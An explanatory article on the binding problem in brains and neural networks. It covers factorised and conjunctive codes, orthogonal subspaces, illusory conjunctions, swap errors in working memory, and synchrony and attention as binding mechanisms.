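# The binding problem in distributed neural codes, and whether orthogonal subspaces solve it

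## What the binding problem is

The binding problem is the problem of how a system that represents several things at once keeps track of which properties belong to which thing. It arises in brains and artificial neural networks because both commonly use distributed codes, in which each item is a pattern of activity over many units (neurons or their artificial counterparts) and each unit is part of the patterns for many items. When two objects are represented on the same units, the activity can contain all of their features without the pairing of features with objects, and binding is whatever preserves that pairing. One recent proposal is that the activity for each object or position varies along its own direction, at right angles to the directions for the others.

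### Four units and two objects

Suppose a system has four units. The first responds to red, the second to blue, the third to anything on the left and the fourth to anything on the right. When two objects appear together, each unit's activity is the sum of its responses to the two objects.

| What is present | red | blue | left | right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red object on the left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
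| blue object on the right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **both of these** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| blue object on the left | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| red object on the right | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **both of these** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both scenes produce (1, 1, 1, 1), so neither a later stage of the network nor a scientist recording from all four units can use this activity to tell them apart. The activity shows that the scene contains red, blue, something on the left and something on the right, but not which color is on which side.

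A single object is unambiguous: a red object on the left gives (1, 0, 1, 0), and no other single object does. Two red objects, which give (2, 0, 1, 1), are also unambiguous because exchanging their colours doesn't change the scene. So the ambiguity arises only when a scene contains at least two objects that differ in both features.

The number of possible pairings grows quickly with the number of objects. If *n* objects all differ in colour and in position, *n*! pairings give the same total, which means 6 pairings for three objects and 120 for five. Extra features add more ambiguity. *From Simple Receptors to Complex Multimodal Percepts*, a review of perceptual binding, gives an example in which six neurons cover colour, shape and position. If two objects differ on all three features, the total is compatible with four scenes, because each colour could go with either shape and either position.

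### Why no decoder can undo the loss

The problem in the example doesn't arise just because the units are so few or so crude. *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization* (Johnston, Fine and colleagues, 2023) gives a general proof. It considers a task in which a monkey sees two gambles, one on each side of a screen, and looks at the one it wants. The monkey's brain has to keep the value of each gamble tied to its side, or the monkey may pick the worse one.

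Write f(p, v) for the average response of the whole population to one offer with value v at position p, and suppose that the response to two offers is the sum of the responses to each:

R = f(p₁, v₁) + f(p₂, v₂)

In a factorised code, f splits into a contribution from value and a separate contribution from position, f(p, v) = g(v) + h(p). The response to the true scene is then

R = g(v₁) + h(p₁) + g(v₂) + h(p₂)

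Now exchange the two values, so that v₂ is at p₁ and v₁ is at p₂:

R′ = g(v₂) + h(p₁) + g(v₁) + h(p₂)

These are the same four terms in a different order, so R − R′ = 0. A high value on the left with a low value on the right produces the same activity as the reverse. A decoder is any procedure that infers the scene from the activity, and none can do better than chance between these two scenes. The best available one, a maximum likelihood decoder, picks the scene under which the observed activity is most probable, but here the activity is equally probable under both. Johnston and colleagues use the term misbinding error for a decoder's pairing of the right features with the wrong objects.

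The proof holds for any g and h. Each neuron's response to value can be a straight line, a bump or a step. A neuron can respond to both value and position, as long as the two effects add. Recording from more neurons doesn't help, because every neuron has the same average response to both scenes. Further processing doesn't help either, because equal inputs to a network give equal outputs.

What does help is dropping the assumption that f splits cleanly. Add a term c(p, v) that depends on the particular combination of position and value. The other terms still cancel, which leaves

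R − R′ = c(p₁, v₁) + c(p₂, v₂) − c(p₁, v₂) − c(p₂, v₁)

If this difference is larger than the noise in the population, a decoder can tell the scenes apart. In the colour example, adding a fifth unit that responds only to a red object on the left would be enough. The first scene would become (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and the second (1, 1, 1, 1, 0). Neuroscientists call such a response nonlinear mixed selectivity, and a code that contains such responses a conjunctive code.

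A factorised code is useful because a value makes the same contribution g(v) wherever it appears, so a reader that has learned to recognise it on the left can recognise it on the right with no further training. The brain modeller Christoph von der Malsburg, in *Binding in Models of Perception and Brain Function*, traced the binding problem to this advantage. Many theories of vision explain how people recognise a pattern anywhere in view by positing feature neurons that ignore position. Each feature then generalises separately, and the information about how the features were related is lost.

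### Directions, subspaces and angles

The geometric version is easier to picture with only two neurons. A graph can show their activity, with the first neuron's on the horizontal axis and the second's on the vertical axis. The pair's state at any moment is a point on the graph, or equivalently an arrow from the origin to that point, called the activity vector. A population of a thousand neurons needs a thousand axes, but the same ideas apply.

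If the value of the left offer rises and everything else stays fixed, the point moves along a line, and that line is the direction for left value. A subspace is a set of directions, such as a line or a plane, and here each subspace is a line. The projection of a point onto a line is the place where a perpendicular from the point meets the line. The subspace correlation of two value directions is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when the directions are parallel and 0 when they are orthogonal (at right angles).

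In one scene, the left offer is worth 3 and the right offer is worth 1, and in a second scene these values are swapped.

- **Parallel.** Both values push the point along the horizontal axis. It lands at 4 in both scenes, and only the total survives. This is the factorised code again, since g(v) is the same displacement on either side.
- **Orthogonal.** The left value moves the point horizontally and the right value moves it vertically. The scenes land at (3, 1) and (1, 3), and projecting onto each axis returns the value for that side with nothing mixed in from the other.
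- **At 60 degrees.** The left value still moves the point horizontally, but each unit of right value moves it 0.5 across and 0.87 up. The scenes land at about (3.5, 0.87) and (2.5, 2.6), so they remain distinct. Projecting the first point onto the left direction gives 3.5, though, because half of the right offer's value has leaked in. This leakage is crosstalk.

A decoder with access to both directions can remove the crosstalk by solving two equations in two unknowns. The directions, (1, 0) and (cos θ, sin θ), form the columns of a matrix, where θ is the angle between them. Johnston and colleagues point out that this matrix has an inverse unless sin θ is zero. Without noise, any angle except 0 and 180 degrees therefore allows exact recovery of both values, but noise makes recovery less accurate at small angles.

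The same neurons can encode both objects along orthogonal directions. Let the first neuron's activity, measured from its resting level, be the left value plus the right value, and let the second neuron's be the left value minus the right value. The two scenes then give (4, 2) and (4, −2). Both neurons respond to both offers, yet the left direction (1, 1) and the right direction (1, −1) are orthogonal. The second neuron encodes the conjunction of value and side, since its activity rises with the left value and falls with the right value.

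The orthogonal-subspace proposal is that neural systems solve the binding problem by giving each object, position or time of presentation its own subspace. The subspace in which activity moves identifies the object, and the distance it moves gives the value, so a downstream circuit can read the value of the left offer by projecting activity onto the left subspace. Johnston and colleagues call this binding-by-subspace, and *Subspace orthogonalization as a mechanism for binding values to space*, an earlier version of their work, raised the possibility that it also solves other binding problems, including the perceptual one. They see two drawbacks in full orthogonality. It needs a separate subspace for every position the system can distinguish, and a population of N neurons has only N mutually perpendicular directions. It also represents the same value in unrelated ways on the left and right,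 so learning about one side would not transfer to the other. They therefore favour semi-orthogonal subspaces, with an angle between parallel and perpendicular, which keep the offers distinct but share part of the value code.

### Where the problem comes from

The example with four units comes from *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1962) by Frank Rosenblatt, who introduced the perceptron, an early neural network that learns from examples. The book describes an experiment on a perceptron with four output units, two for shape (triangle or square) and two for position (top or bottom half of the field). After training on single shapes, the network receives a triangle in the top half and a square in the bottom half at the same time.

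Rosenblatt had already considered a simpler case, in which two trained stimuli were shown together to a perceptron with two output units. If signals ran only forward through the network, it might equally well give any combination of outputs. For the experiment with four outputs, he added connections from the outputs back to the middle layer. He predicted that the network would then output either "triangle, top" or "square, bottom", and would not combine the shape of one object with the position of the other. Suppose the "triangle" output comes on first. Its feedback changes which middle-layer units are active, and the active units that training has tied to a triangle at the top now outweigh those tied to a square at the bottom, so the "top" output comes on next.

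Rosenblatt presented this as selective attention. It only partly solves the binding problem, because the network gets a consistent description by ignoring one of the objects, and an animal comparing two offers needs to represent both. In a later chapter, on how a perceiver picks out a figure as a single unit, he left the problem open and called it "one of the most severe challenges to all theories of brain mechanisms".

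Von der Malsburg (1981), in *The Correlation Theory of Brain Function*, argued that conventional brain theory has no way to express relations between active cells, such as the fact that they represent parts of the same object. In his later review, he credits the four-unit example to Rosenblatt but places the units inside the system instead of at its output. Four neurons respectively detect a triangle, a square, anything in the upper field and anything in the lower field. A fifth is meant to detect a square in the upper field by firing when the "square" and "upper" neurons are both active, but it also fires when a triangle appears above a square. Von der Malsburg called the underlying fusion of features the "superposition catastrophe". As a remedy, he proposed that neurons representing the same object fire in synchrony. In *The What and Why of Binding* (1999), he notes that Legéndy in 1970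 and Milner in 1974 had mentioned the idea before him.

### Feature binding, variable binding and the unity of consciousness

Researchers use the name "binding problem" for several different problems. *The necessity of connection structures in neural models of variable binding* describes a review by Feldman that distinguished coordination, the subjective unity of perception, visual feature binding and variable binding.

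Feature binding concerns which properties of perceived objects go together, such as which colour goes with which shape, or which value goes with which side. Variable binding concerns which filler goes with which role. In "the dog bit the man", the roles are biter and bitten, and the fillers are the dog and the man. A code that adds one pattern for each filler and one for each role gives the same total for "the man bit the dog". The proof is the same as before, with roles in place of positions. Von der Malsburg treated variable binding, which arises in logic and rule-based systems, as a special case of the general problem, and reported that the term "binding" comes from it.

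Scenes and sentences make somewhat different demands on binding. Objects in a scene usually have different locations, so a visual system can attach each object's other features to its location. Roles in a sentence are more abstract, and almost any filler can appear in any role, including fillers the system has never encountered in that role. A filler can also have internal structure, as in "the man who fed the dog". Tensor products, which combine a role and a filler by multiplication, are one scheme designed for such cases.

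The unity of consciousness is a separate matter. People experience a red ball as one thing and a whole scene as unified, and philosophers and neuroscientists have asked how separate brain processes could produce such an experience. Antti Revonsuo compared published statements of the binding problem and found that some concern this experience while others never mention it. The neuroscientist Semir Zeki, for example, described the task as determining whether the same stimulus is activating different cells. That is a question about information, as is the question of orthogonal subspaces. Finding out whether the pairing of features can be recovered from the activity, and whether the system uses it, would not explain why experience seems unified.

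Some vision scientists doubt that the binding problem, even in the informational sense, is the one researchers first envisaged, because many visual neurons respond jointly to several features. The proof applies only to purely additive codes, and neurons with truly conjunctive responses would supply the missing term. But that term has to be large enough, and cover enough combinations, to settle each pairing despite the noise. *Suggestions that there is no visual binding problem ignore evidence* responds to these doubts with cases in which people see the wrong combinations of colour and movement, which would be hard to explain if joint responses had removed the problem altogether.

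## Binding errors in human perception and memory

People sometimes report a green X and a red O after seeing a red X and a green O. Psychologists have taken such errors as evidence that the brain can register the features of several objects without recording which feature belongs to which object. But guessing, forgetting or confusing two locations can also lead to the same report.

### Feature integration theory

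Treisman and Gelade (1980), in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, proposed that the visual system first registers colours, orientations, brightnesses and directions of movement as separate features. It does this automatically and across the whole scene at once. Treisman, in *Visual Coding of Features and Objects*, later described this stage as a set of maps, one for each feature. The maps resemble a factorised code in that activity in the "red" map shows that something red is present, but not what shape it has.

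Attention then binds these features. A master map of locations connects to all the feature maps. When a person attends to one location, the system retrieves the features there, such as "red" and "horizontal", and joins them into a single object. Attention then moves to the next location. Processing one object at a time avoids the ambiguity of the four-unit example. Treisman and Gelade thought that memory stores the object as a compound, although its features can separate again as the memory decays.

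Features outside the focus of attention also combine before a person becomes aware of them. Expectation guides some of these combinations, so people are unlikely to see a blue sun in a yellow sky. Without such expectations, features may combine at random, producing errors that Treisman and Gelade called illusory conjunctions.

Their own experiments tested the theory mostly by timing visual searches. In one, six people looked for a green T among brown Ts and green Xs, on cards with 1, 5, 15 or 30 letters. Every other letter shared either the target's colour or its shape, so only the combination identified it. Each extra letter added about 29 milliseconds when the target was present and 67 milliseconds when it was absent. Checking letters one by one would produce roughly this difference, because a searcher who stops at the target checks only half the letters on average. The same people also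 searched for a blue letter or an S among the same brown Ts and green Xs. A single feature was enough to identify these targets, and each extra letter added only 3 milliseconds when a target was present.

With one letter on the card, people recognised the green T about as fast as the blue letter or the S. Combining features slowed them only when there were several objects, as the theory predicts. General difficulty doesn't explain the slowdown, because searches for a medium-sized ellipse among smaller and larger ones sometimes took three seconds, yet search time didn't rise in a straight line with the number of ellipses, as it did for the green T.

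But Treisman and Ken Nakayama both later found that people can search much faster for some combinations of very distinct features, such as colour and size. People may do this by ignoring a whole group at once, such as everything moving sideways, and then looking for a single feature among the remaining items. Slow searches are also only indirect evidence about binding, because they don't show that anyone saw a wrong combination.

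### Illusory conjunctions

In *Illusory Conjunctions in the Perception of Objects*, Treisman and Schmidt (1982) tested whether people combine features wrongly. In one version of the task, people saw two digits and several coloured letters for about 200 milliseconds. They had to report the digits first, which kept them from attending to each letter in turn, and then any letters they had seen, with their colours. According to Treisman, people reported illusory conjunctions, or wrong pairings of letter and colour, on about a third of trials, nearly as often as correct pairings.

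In another experiment, four coloured shapes appeared in two rows between the digits. Each was a circle or a triangle, large or small, and filled or hollow. After the display, a marker showed which shape to describe. *Intrusions into the shadow of attention* (Henderson and McClelland, 2020) explains how Treisman and Schmidt allowed for guessing. A person who guesses will sometimes name a feature of another shape (a conjunction error) and sometimes a feature that was nowhere in the display (a feature error). Treisman and Schmidt therefore inferred illusory conjunctions only where conjunction errors outnumbered feature errors. Conjunction errors were more frequent in this experiment, but the excess disappeared in an experiment without the digit task.

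People mistakenly gave one object's color to another even when the two objects looked different. They were as likely to give a large triangle the blue of a small outlined circle as the blue of another large triangle. They also recombined parts of shapes. When Treisman and Paterson asked people to look for a dollar sign in displays of S's and diagonal lines, people often reported one that wasn't there, and they did so just as often when the diagonals were sides of triangles.

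Treisman and Gelade also found that people could identify a feature without knowing where it was. People had to say whether a display contained an orange letter or an H, and where that target was. When they placed the target more than one square from its true position, they still identified it correctly about 70 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

### Patients with parietal damage

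One patient, R.M., made binding errors without brief displays or competing tasks. Two strokes had damaged his posterior parietal cortex, a region involved in spatial perception, on both sides of the brain. This left him with Balint's syndrome, in which a person is aware of only one object at a time. When Stacia Friedman-Hill, Lynn Robertson and Treisman showed him a red X and a yellow O, he reported a yellow X, according to UC Davis' *Patient Reveals Clues to How Brain 'Binds' Images Together*. He also described a colour as "floating off to one side". He made errors even when he could look freely for as long as 10 seconds, and in one test they occurred on 23 per cent of trials.

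Patient R.M. couldn't say where objects were, even while staring at them. *The Neuropsychology of Feature Binding and Conscious Perception* reports that he could still search for a single feature fairly well but had great difficulty searching for a combination of features. Both findings fit the theory that people bind features through their shared location. But they come from one person with severe damage, and they don't show whether healthy people can also bind features in other ways.

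A patient with damage to one parietal lobe allows a more controlled comparison, because the undamaged side serves as a baseline. Cohen and Rafal (1991), in *Attention and Feature Integration*, had such a patient attend to digits in the middle of the visual field. She made many more illusory conjunctions on the side opposite the damage than on the other side. Without the digit task, she made far fewer on the affected side.

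### Are the errors guesses, location confusions or lapses of memory?

Illusory conjunctions in healthy people could have several causes besides faulty binding. One is crowding, in which nearby objects make each other harder to perceive, especially away from the centre of gaze. Crowding typically occurs when two objects are closer together than about half the target's distance from the point of gaze. Henderson and McClelland note that most published illusory conjunctions involved objects this close. In one such experiment, by Prinzmetal and colleagues, people made the errors whether or not they had a second task, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a lack of attention causes them. Another possible explanation is that people have only a rough sense of where each colour was.

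Crowding can't explain every case, because some experiments, including Treisman and Schmidt's, found errors between objects much farther apart, sometimes on opposite sides of the point of gaze. But people in those experiments usually reported the digits before the coloured objects, so they may have seen the right combination and then forgotten it. Navon and Ehrlich (1995), in *Illusory conjunctions*, also pointed out that the conditions with and without the digit task differed in how long the display lasted, how soon people responded, and how certain they were of the target's location, any of which might have changed the error rate.

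Henderson and McClelland tested these possibilities with two digits and two coloured letters. The target letter was an X or an F, and the distractor was an O on the other side of the screen. There were four possible colours, so someone guessing would name the distractor's colour a quarter of the time and one of the two absent colours half the time. Half the rate of absent-colour errors therefore estimates the rate of conjunction errors caused by guessing. The last column shows the conjunction error rate minus this estimate.

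| Task | Distractor's colour (%) | Absent colour (%) | Excess over guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report digits, then letter | 7.9 | 5.9 | 5.0 |
| Ignore digits | 4.2 | 10.6 | −1.1 |
| Report letter, then digits | 2.6 | 4.5 | 0.4 |
| Order given after display: digits first | 9.4 | 3.9 | 7.5 |
| Order given after display: letter first | 5.4 | 2.9 | 4.0 |

When people knew they would report the letter first, the excess nearly vanished. That could mean the errors come from forgetting, or that people paid more attention to the letter. In the last experiment, people learned the order only after the display had gone, so they couldn't prepare differently for the two orders. Reporting the letter first still reduced the excess but didn't remove it, so forgetting explains some of the errors but probably not all of them. The excess is much smaller than the third of trials in Treisman's account,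 although her participants had several letters to report and this calculation subtracts guesses.

The positions of the errors also challenge feature integration theory. If features float free within a spotlight of attention, two letters should exchange colours only when both are inside it. In the first experiment, errors depended on whether the target was just inside the nearest digit, but the distractor's position made little difference. Henderson and McClelland suggest that attending to a digit weakens perception of letters between it and the centre of gaze, so those letters can be seen in a colour from elsewhere.

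### Swap errors in working memory

Memory experiments can measure errors more finely because people respond on a continuous scale. In a typical continuous-report task, a person sees several tilted bars, waits about a second, and then sees a cue at the location of one of them. The person turns a dial to reproduce that bar's tilt. The cued item is the target, location is the cue feature, and tilt is the report feature. In a swap error, the person reports the report feature of a different item.

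Any single response near another item's tilt might be a coincidence. Bays, Catalao and Husain (2009) therefore estimated swap rates from the whole distribution of responses, with a model that mixes three components. As the software package *mixtur* sets it out, the probability of a response x is

p(x) = p_t φ(x − θ) + p_n · (1/n) Σ φ(x − θᵢ) + p_u · 1/(2π)

Here θ is the target's value, the θᵢ are the values of the n other items, and φ is a bell-shaped curve wrapped around a circle. A response is based on the target with probability p_t, is based on another item with probability p_n, and is a random guess with probability p_u, where the three probabilities add up to 1. The last term is flat because a guess is equally likely to take any value. The model uses the same precision for memories of the target and of the other items.

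*Introducing ART*, which used a similar task with sounds, fitted this model to people's memory for two tones. It estimated that 71 per cent of responses were based on the target, 11 per cent were swaps and 18 per cent were guesses. Suppose the two tones are on opposite sides of the response circle, and two-thirds of the responses based on a tone fall within 30 degrees of it. In 100 trials, about 7 swaps will land within 30 degrees of the wrong tone. About 3 guesses will also land there, because that 60-degree range covers a sixth of the circle. The model can estimate the number of swaps, but it can't identify which of these 10 responses were swaps.

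Even the estimated rates depend on the model's assumptions. The flat component suggests that people sometimes have no information about an item, but a very imprecise memory can produce responses that look much like guesses. *Little Support for Discrete Item Limits in Visual Working Memory* found that errors clustered around the correct colour at every number of items tested, even for the items people reported last.

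### Three explanations of a swap

Suppose a person has to remember two bars, one tilted 30 degrees at the top of the screen and one tilted 50 degrees at the bottom. The cue is now a line tilted 30 degrees, and the person has to say where the matching bar was. The right answer is "top", but the person answers "bottom".

Memory may pair the features incorrectly, an error called misbinding. If it stores 50 degrees at the top and 30 degrees at the bottom, a person trying to recall where 30 degrees was will retrieve "bottom".

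Alternatively, the person may pair each tilt with the right location but remember the tilts imprecisely. If they remember the top bar as tilted 10 degrees and the bottom bar as tilted 42 degrees, the bottom bar matches the cue better, so they choose the wrong item to report.

The person may also have forgotten the top bar altogether and chosen to report the location of the only bar they remember. Researchers call this strategic guessing.

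All three routes lead to the same response, so a swap error doesn't by itself show misbinding. This matters for studies that link attention to binding in memory. *Attention is Required for Maintenance of Feature Binding in Visual Working Memory*, for instance, found that a harder visual search task led to more responses away from the remembered target direction. This increase could reflect either lost pairings or a noisier memory of the cue feature.

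The explanations make different predictions across many trials. If memory has exchanged two items' locations, a swap should follow whether the cue is a location or a tilt. If swaps result from imprecise memory of the cue feature, they should be more common when people remember that feature poorly and when another item closely resembles the cue. Earlier experiments had found both patterns. For example, people made more swaps when they used colour to recall location than when they used location to recall colour. These results made cue imprecision a likely cause of some swaps, but not necessarily all.

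### Can imprecise cue memory explain every swap?

McMaster, Tomić and colleagues (2022), in *Swap errors in visual working memory are fully explained by cue-feature variability*, tested whether swap errors have any cause besides variability in memory for the cue feature. In their first experiment, ten people saw six ellipses arranged in a circle for two seconds. In some blocks they used an ellipse's location to recall its tilt, and in others its tilt to recall its location. Some ellipses were nearly round, which made their tilt harder to remember.

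McMaster and colleagues used people's errors in reporting tilt, a measure of how imprecisely they remembered it, to predict swaps when tilt was the cue. For each trial, they drew six errors from the same person's tilt reports and added one error to each ellipse's true tilt. If the altered tilt closest to the cue belonged to the wrong ellipse, the simulated trial counted as a swap. They repeated this 1,000 times per trial, with no parameters to adjust.

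When tilt was the cue, people chose a location closest to a wrong ellipse (a swap) on 48 per cent of trials with the most elongated ellipses and 65 per cent with the roundest. Pointing at random would give 83 per cent, since five of the six ellipses were wrong. The simulation closely matched the observed rates. A second experiment replaced the ellipses with four patches of moving dots and varied the share of dots moving in the same direction. As the motion became clearer, the observed swap rate fell from 55 to 42 to 24 per cent, and the predicted rate fell from 55 to 36 to 22 per cent.

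Neither experiment showed much sign of swaps when location was the cue. This counts against wrong pairings as a major cause, because an exchanged pair should produce errors in both directions. It also counts against strategic guessing, since people who had forgotten an item's tilt could have reported another item's tilt.

The evidence that imprecision explains every swap is weaker. Each experiment had only ten participants, and the average swap rates had standard errors of 3 to 6 percentage points, so a small number of misbindings could have gone unnoticed. The simulation also treats every error in reporting tilt as imprecision, so if some of those errors were really swaps, its predictions would already include them. The main analysis found no sign of this, but another method estimated 39 per cent swaps in tilt reports for the roundest ellipses, possibly because swap estimates are unreliable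 when responses are so scattered.

Comparisons of formal models also supported this view, though less clearly in the second experiment. McMaster and colleagues compared a model in which all swaps come from imprecise memory of the cue with the interference model, which also allows swaps that don't depend on the cue. The cue-only model fitted better in both experiments. Within the interference model, however, removing the cue-independent swaps clearly improved the fit only in the first experiment. In the second, two statistical criteria disagreed about whether to keep them.

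In the best-fitting model, imprecision also includes having no memory of the cue feature. In the second experiment, the target's cue feature was missing from memory on 75 to 89 per cent of simulated swap trials, depending on how clear the motion was. Strategic guessing also begins with missing information, but the person deliberately reports another item for that reason, whereas in the model the person picks the item that seems to match the cue best, as on every other trial.

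A third experiment tested 243 people online, with location as the cue. Unexpectedly, people tended to report the item directly opposite the cued location, even though other items were closer to it. McMaster and colleagues suggest that people remember positions partly in a form that doesn't preserve distance. If so, two distant locations can still be similar as cues, and a swap between them doesn't necessarily mean that the pairing of item and location was lost.

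These experiments mostly test how people retrieve items they had time to see. The ellipses stayed on screen for two seconds, ten times as long as Treisman and Schmidt's letters, and people had no competing task. Features could still combine wrongly during a brief glance, before memory stores them.

Using brain imaging, Cai, Fulvio and colleagues (2020) found in *The Role of Location-Context Binding in Nonspatial Visual Working Memory* that people who often made swap errors had weaker representations of both the location and the tilt of the cued item at recall. Imprecise cue memory would weaken the representation of location, but so could a failure to bind the tilt to its location in the first place.

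## Conjunction neurons, attention and synchrony

People can usually tell which colour belongs to which shape, so the brain must have some way of keeping track of the pairings. Orthogonal subspaces are a fairly recent explanation. Older explanations rely on neurons that respond to particular combinations, on the timing or rate of firing, or on brief changes in the synapses between neurons.

### Neurons for combinations

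The most direct solution is to have a neuron for each combination of features, like the fifth unit added to the four-unit example. Roelfsema (2023), in *Solving the binding problem*, notes that many neurons in the visual cortex respond to combinations, such as red vertical lines. They respond as signals first pass through the visual system, so this kind of binding takes no extra time.

The difficulty with conjunction neurons is the number required. If objects have *k* features and each feature can take *n* values, there are *n*ᵏ combinations. With four features of ten values each, a conjunctive code needs 10,000 neurons and a factorised code needs 40. A fifth such feature raises these totals to 100,000 and 50. Barbosa and Compte (2015), in *A biophysical neural network model for visual working memory*, give this exponential growth as a drawback of conjunctive neurons. A brain may have neurons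 that respond to zebras, but as Roelfsema points out, it is unlikely to have one for the exact arrangement of features in a particular picture of a zebra.

The count is much smaller if each neuron combines only two features, one of which is location. Suppose the four features are location, colour, shape and size, with ten values each. Three populations, each pairing location with one of the other features, need 10 × 10 units apiece, or 300 in total. No neuron pairs colour with shape, but a colour and a shape belong together if they are at the same location.

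Schneegans and Bays (2017), in *Neural Architecture for Feature Binding in Visual Working Memory*, found evidence that human memory works this way. Eight people memorised six coloured, tilted bars. A cue then showed the colour or tilt of one bar, and they reported its location and its other feature. If memory links colour and tilt only through location, a person who is cued with a colour and chooses another bar's location should also report that bar's tilt. With a direct link between colour and tilt, the person could choose the wrong location and still report the right tilt.

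People's reports followed the second pattern. When they chose another bar's location, their other answer clustered around that bar's feature, with no bias towards the correct one. The sizes of the two errors correlated at 0.31 when the cue was a tilt and 0.33 when it was a colour. A model that binds features through location gave 0.34 and 0.30, while a model that binds them directly gave values below 0.03. Earlier experiments that used location as the cue had found only weak correlations between errors in different features, as expected if people use location to retrieve each feature separately. *Mechanisms of feature binding in visual working memory* (Brown, Kasem and colleagues, 2021) replicated these results with matched stimuli.

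In the model, swap errors come from imprecise memory for the cue, an explanation McMaster and colleagues later gave too. When fitted to an experiment with coloured discs, the model produced swaps on 16 per cent of trials with a location cue and about half of trials with a colour cue, because its neurons were more sharply tuned to location.

Location can't explain all binding, because people can remember several objects that appear one after another in the same place. Schneegans and Bays suggest that time might play a similar role to location in these cases, or that memory assigns the objects to unoccupied locations. Their model also avoids the superposition problem by giving each remembered item a separate pattern of activity, so the patterns never add together.

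### Several objects in one population

*A Probabilistic Palimpsest Model of Visual Short-term Memory* (Matthey, Bays and Dayan, 2015) had already described a memory in which the patterns do add together. Each item produces a pattern over the same units, typically 200, and memory holds the noisy sum, like a palimpsest, a manuscript with new writing on top of old. Some units respond to colour or tilt alone, and others to a combination of the two. To recall the tilt of the red bar, the model calculates the probability of each tilt, given the summed activity and the colour red, and draws an answer from those probabilities.

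When the population has only single-feature units and stores two bars, both tilts are equally probable, as the proof about factorised codes implies. Adding conjunctive units makes the wrong tilt less probable, and misbinding falls sharply once they make up about 40 per cent of the population. At 50 per cent or more, over three-quarters of responses are based on the right bar. But conjunctive units are less efficient at representing a single feature, so replacing single-feature units with them makes recall less precise. A mixture with 85 per cent conjunctive units matched people's errors better than the pure single-feature code, which made too many swaps, or the pure conjunctive code, which made almost none.

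A mixed population can also be smaller, because its conjunctive units can be coarse. Suppose single-feature units record four features in ten steps each, while conjunctive units distinguish only three broad ranges of each feature. The population then needs 40 + 3⁴ = 121 units instead of 10,000. The number still grows exponentially with the number of features, though with a base of 3 instead of 10, and a pairing can become ambiguous when two objects fall within the same range. Matthey and colleagues found a similar limit in their model, where a larger share of conjunctive units didn't help when three items were similar enough to fall within the range of a single conjunctive unit.

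The conjunctive units don't need an orderly layout either. In another version of the model, each unit in a second layer added up the activity of a random selection of single-feature units and responded only when the sum passed a threshold. Nobody designed these units to detect particular combinations, but they carried enough information to pair the features. People's precision declines as the number of items grows, and this version matched that decline about as well as the first.

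### Synchrony

Von der Malsburg proposed binding by synchrony to avoid needing a neuron for every combination of features. In this scheme, a neuron's firing rate shows how strongly its feature is present, and the timing of its spikes shows which object the feature belongs to. In the four-unit example, the "red" and "left" units could fire together at the start of each 25-millisecond cycle, and the "blue" and "right" units halfway through it. Swapping the colours would change which units fire together but not their average firing rates.

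*Across-Area Synchronization Supports Feature Integration in a Biophysical Network Model* (2021) describes how this could work in memory. The simulated network has one area for colour and one for location. A patch of active neurons represents each remembered value, and different patches in the same area fire at different phases of an oscillation. Weak connections between the areas keep each colour's patch synchronized with the patch for its location. Sometimes a colour's patch abruptly changes its timing relative to the location patches, which produces a swap error.

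The best-known evidence comes from Gray and colleagues' 1989 recordings in anaesthetised cats. Neurons about 7 millimetres apart in the visual cortex fired in closer synchrony when a single bar stimulated both than when two separate bars did. Shadlen and Movshon (1999) point out in *Synchrony Unbound* that the published report contains only two such cases. The cats also made no perceptual judgements, so the link to binding was circumstantial.

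Shadlen and Movshon also object to the mechanism itself. Synchrony could signal which features belong together, but another process must first determine this and make the corresponding neurons fire in step. Other neurons must then detect the synchrony. A neuron that fires only when the "red" and "left" units fire together is a conjunction neuron, so the next stage would contain the same kind of unit that synchrony was meant to replace.

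They also doubt that a neuron could tell meaningful coincidences from chance ones. If a neuron had ten inputs, each firing at random ten times a second, only about 1.4 per cent of input spikes would be followed by at least three more within 5 milliseconds. Groups of four would occur by chance about once a second, so real ones might stand out. But a neuron in the cortex has 3,000 to 10,000 synapses and receives several hundred excitatory spikes for each one it fires, so many will arrive together by chance. Synchrony may also limit how many objects can be represented at once. If it is accurate only to within 5 to 10 milliseconds, a 25-millisecond cycle has room for just a handful. That limit may not matter much, since people's memory also gets worse with more objects.

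Later experiments have mostly counted against synchrony. Roelfsema, who contributed to some of the early research in its favour, describes an experiment in which monkeys mentally traced one curve and ignored another. Neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, were no more synchronised when they responded to the same curve than to different ones. One of the three monkeys showed no synchrony. *Does neuronal synchrony underlie visual feature grouping* (2005) also reports that synchrony in a motion-sensitive area depended little on which features belonged together.

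Histed and Maunsell used light to make neurons in mouse V1 fire either in a brief burst or over 100 milliseconds. Mice detected both equally well when the number of spikes was the same, which suggests that synchronised input has no special effect on later areas. Fast synchrony also disappears over a few millimetres of cortex, which makes it hard for synchrony to link the neurons that respond to an animal's head and legs, since these can be centimetres apart.

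A result from monkeys holding two items in memory gives more support to a role for timing. Siegel and colleagues could decode an item about 7 per cent more accurately at its best phase of the oscillation than at its worst, and the best phase differed between the two items. But Roelfsema notes that accuracy stayed above 90 per cent of its maximum at every phase, so most of the information didn't depend on timing.

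### Attention and firing rates

Roelfsema argues that higher firing rates bind features. When an animal attends to an object, neurons that respond to its features fire faster, and later areas can treat the faster neurons as a group. This is a neural version of Treisman's idea that attention binds the features of one object at a time.

Suppose attention to position p₁ multiplies the response to the object there by *a*, which is greater than 1. In a factorised code, the response to two objects becomes

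R = a[g(v₁) + h(p₁)] + g(v₂) + h(p₂)

Exchanging the two values now changes the activity:

R − R′ = (a − 1)[g(v₁) − g(v₂)]

In the four-unit example, with attention on the left and *a* = 1.5, a red object on the left and a blue one on the right produce the activity (1.5, 1, 1.5, 1). Swapping the colours changes it to (1, 1.5, 1.5, 1).

If attention enhances the features of one of two objects, the remaining features must belong to the other. With three objects, it is unclear which of the remaining features belong together until attention moves to a second object. In theory, the brain could enhance each object's features to a different level, but Roelfsema doubts that later areas could select, say, the second-highest level. In an experiment with several curves, people grouped the parts of only one curve at a time.

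The equations assume that attention has already enhanced the correct neurons. If a person attends to the left, enhancement has to reach "red" and not "blue", but nothing in a purely factorised code connects "left" with either. In Roelfsema's account, enhancement spreads through feedback from higher areas and connections between neurons in the same area. Many neurons in early visual areas respond to a feature at a particular location, so they could guide this spread. The account therefore still depends on some conjunctive coding.

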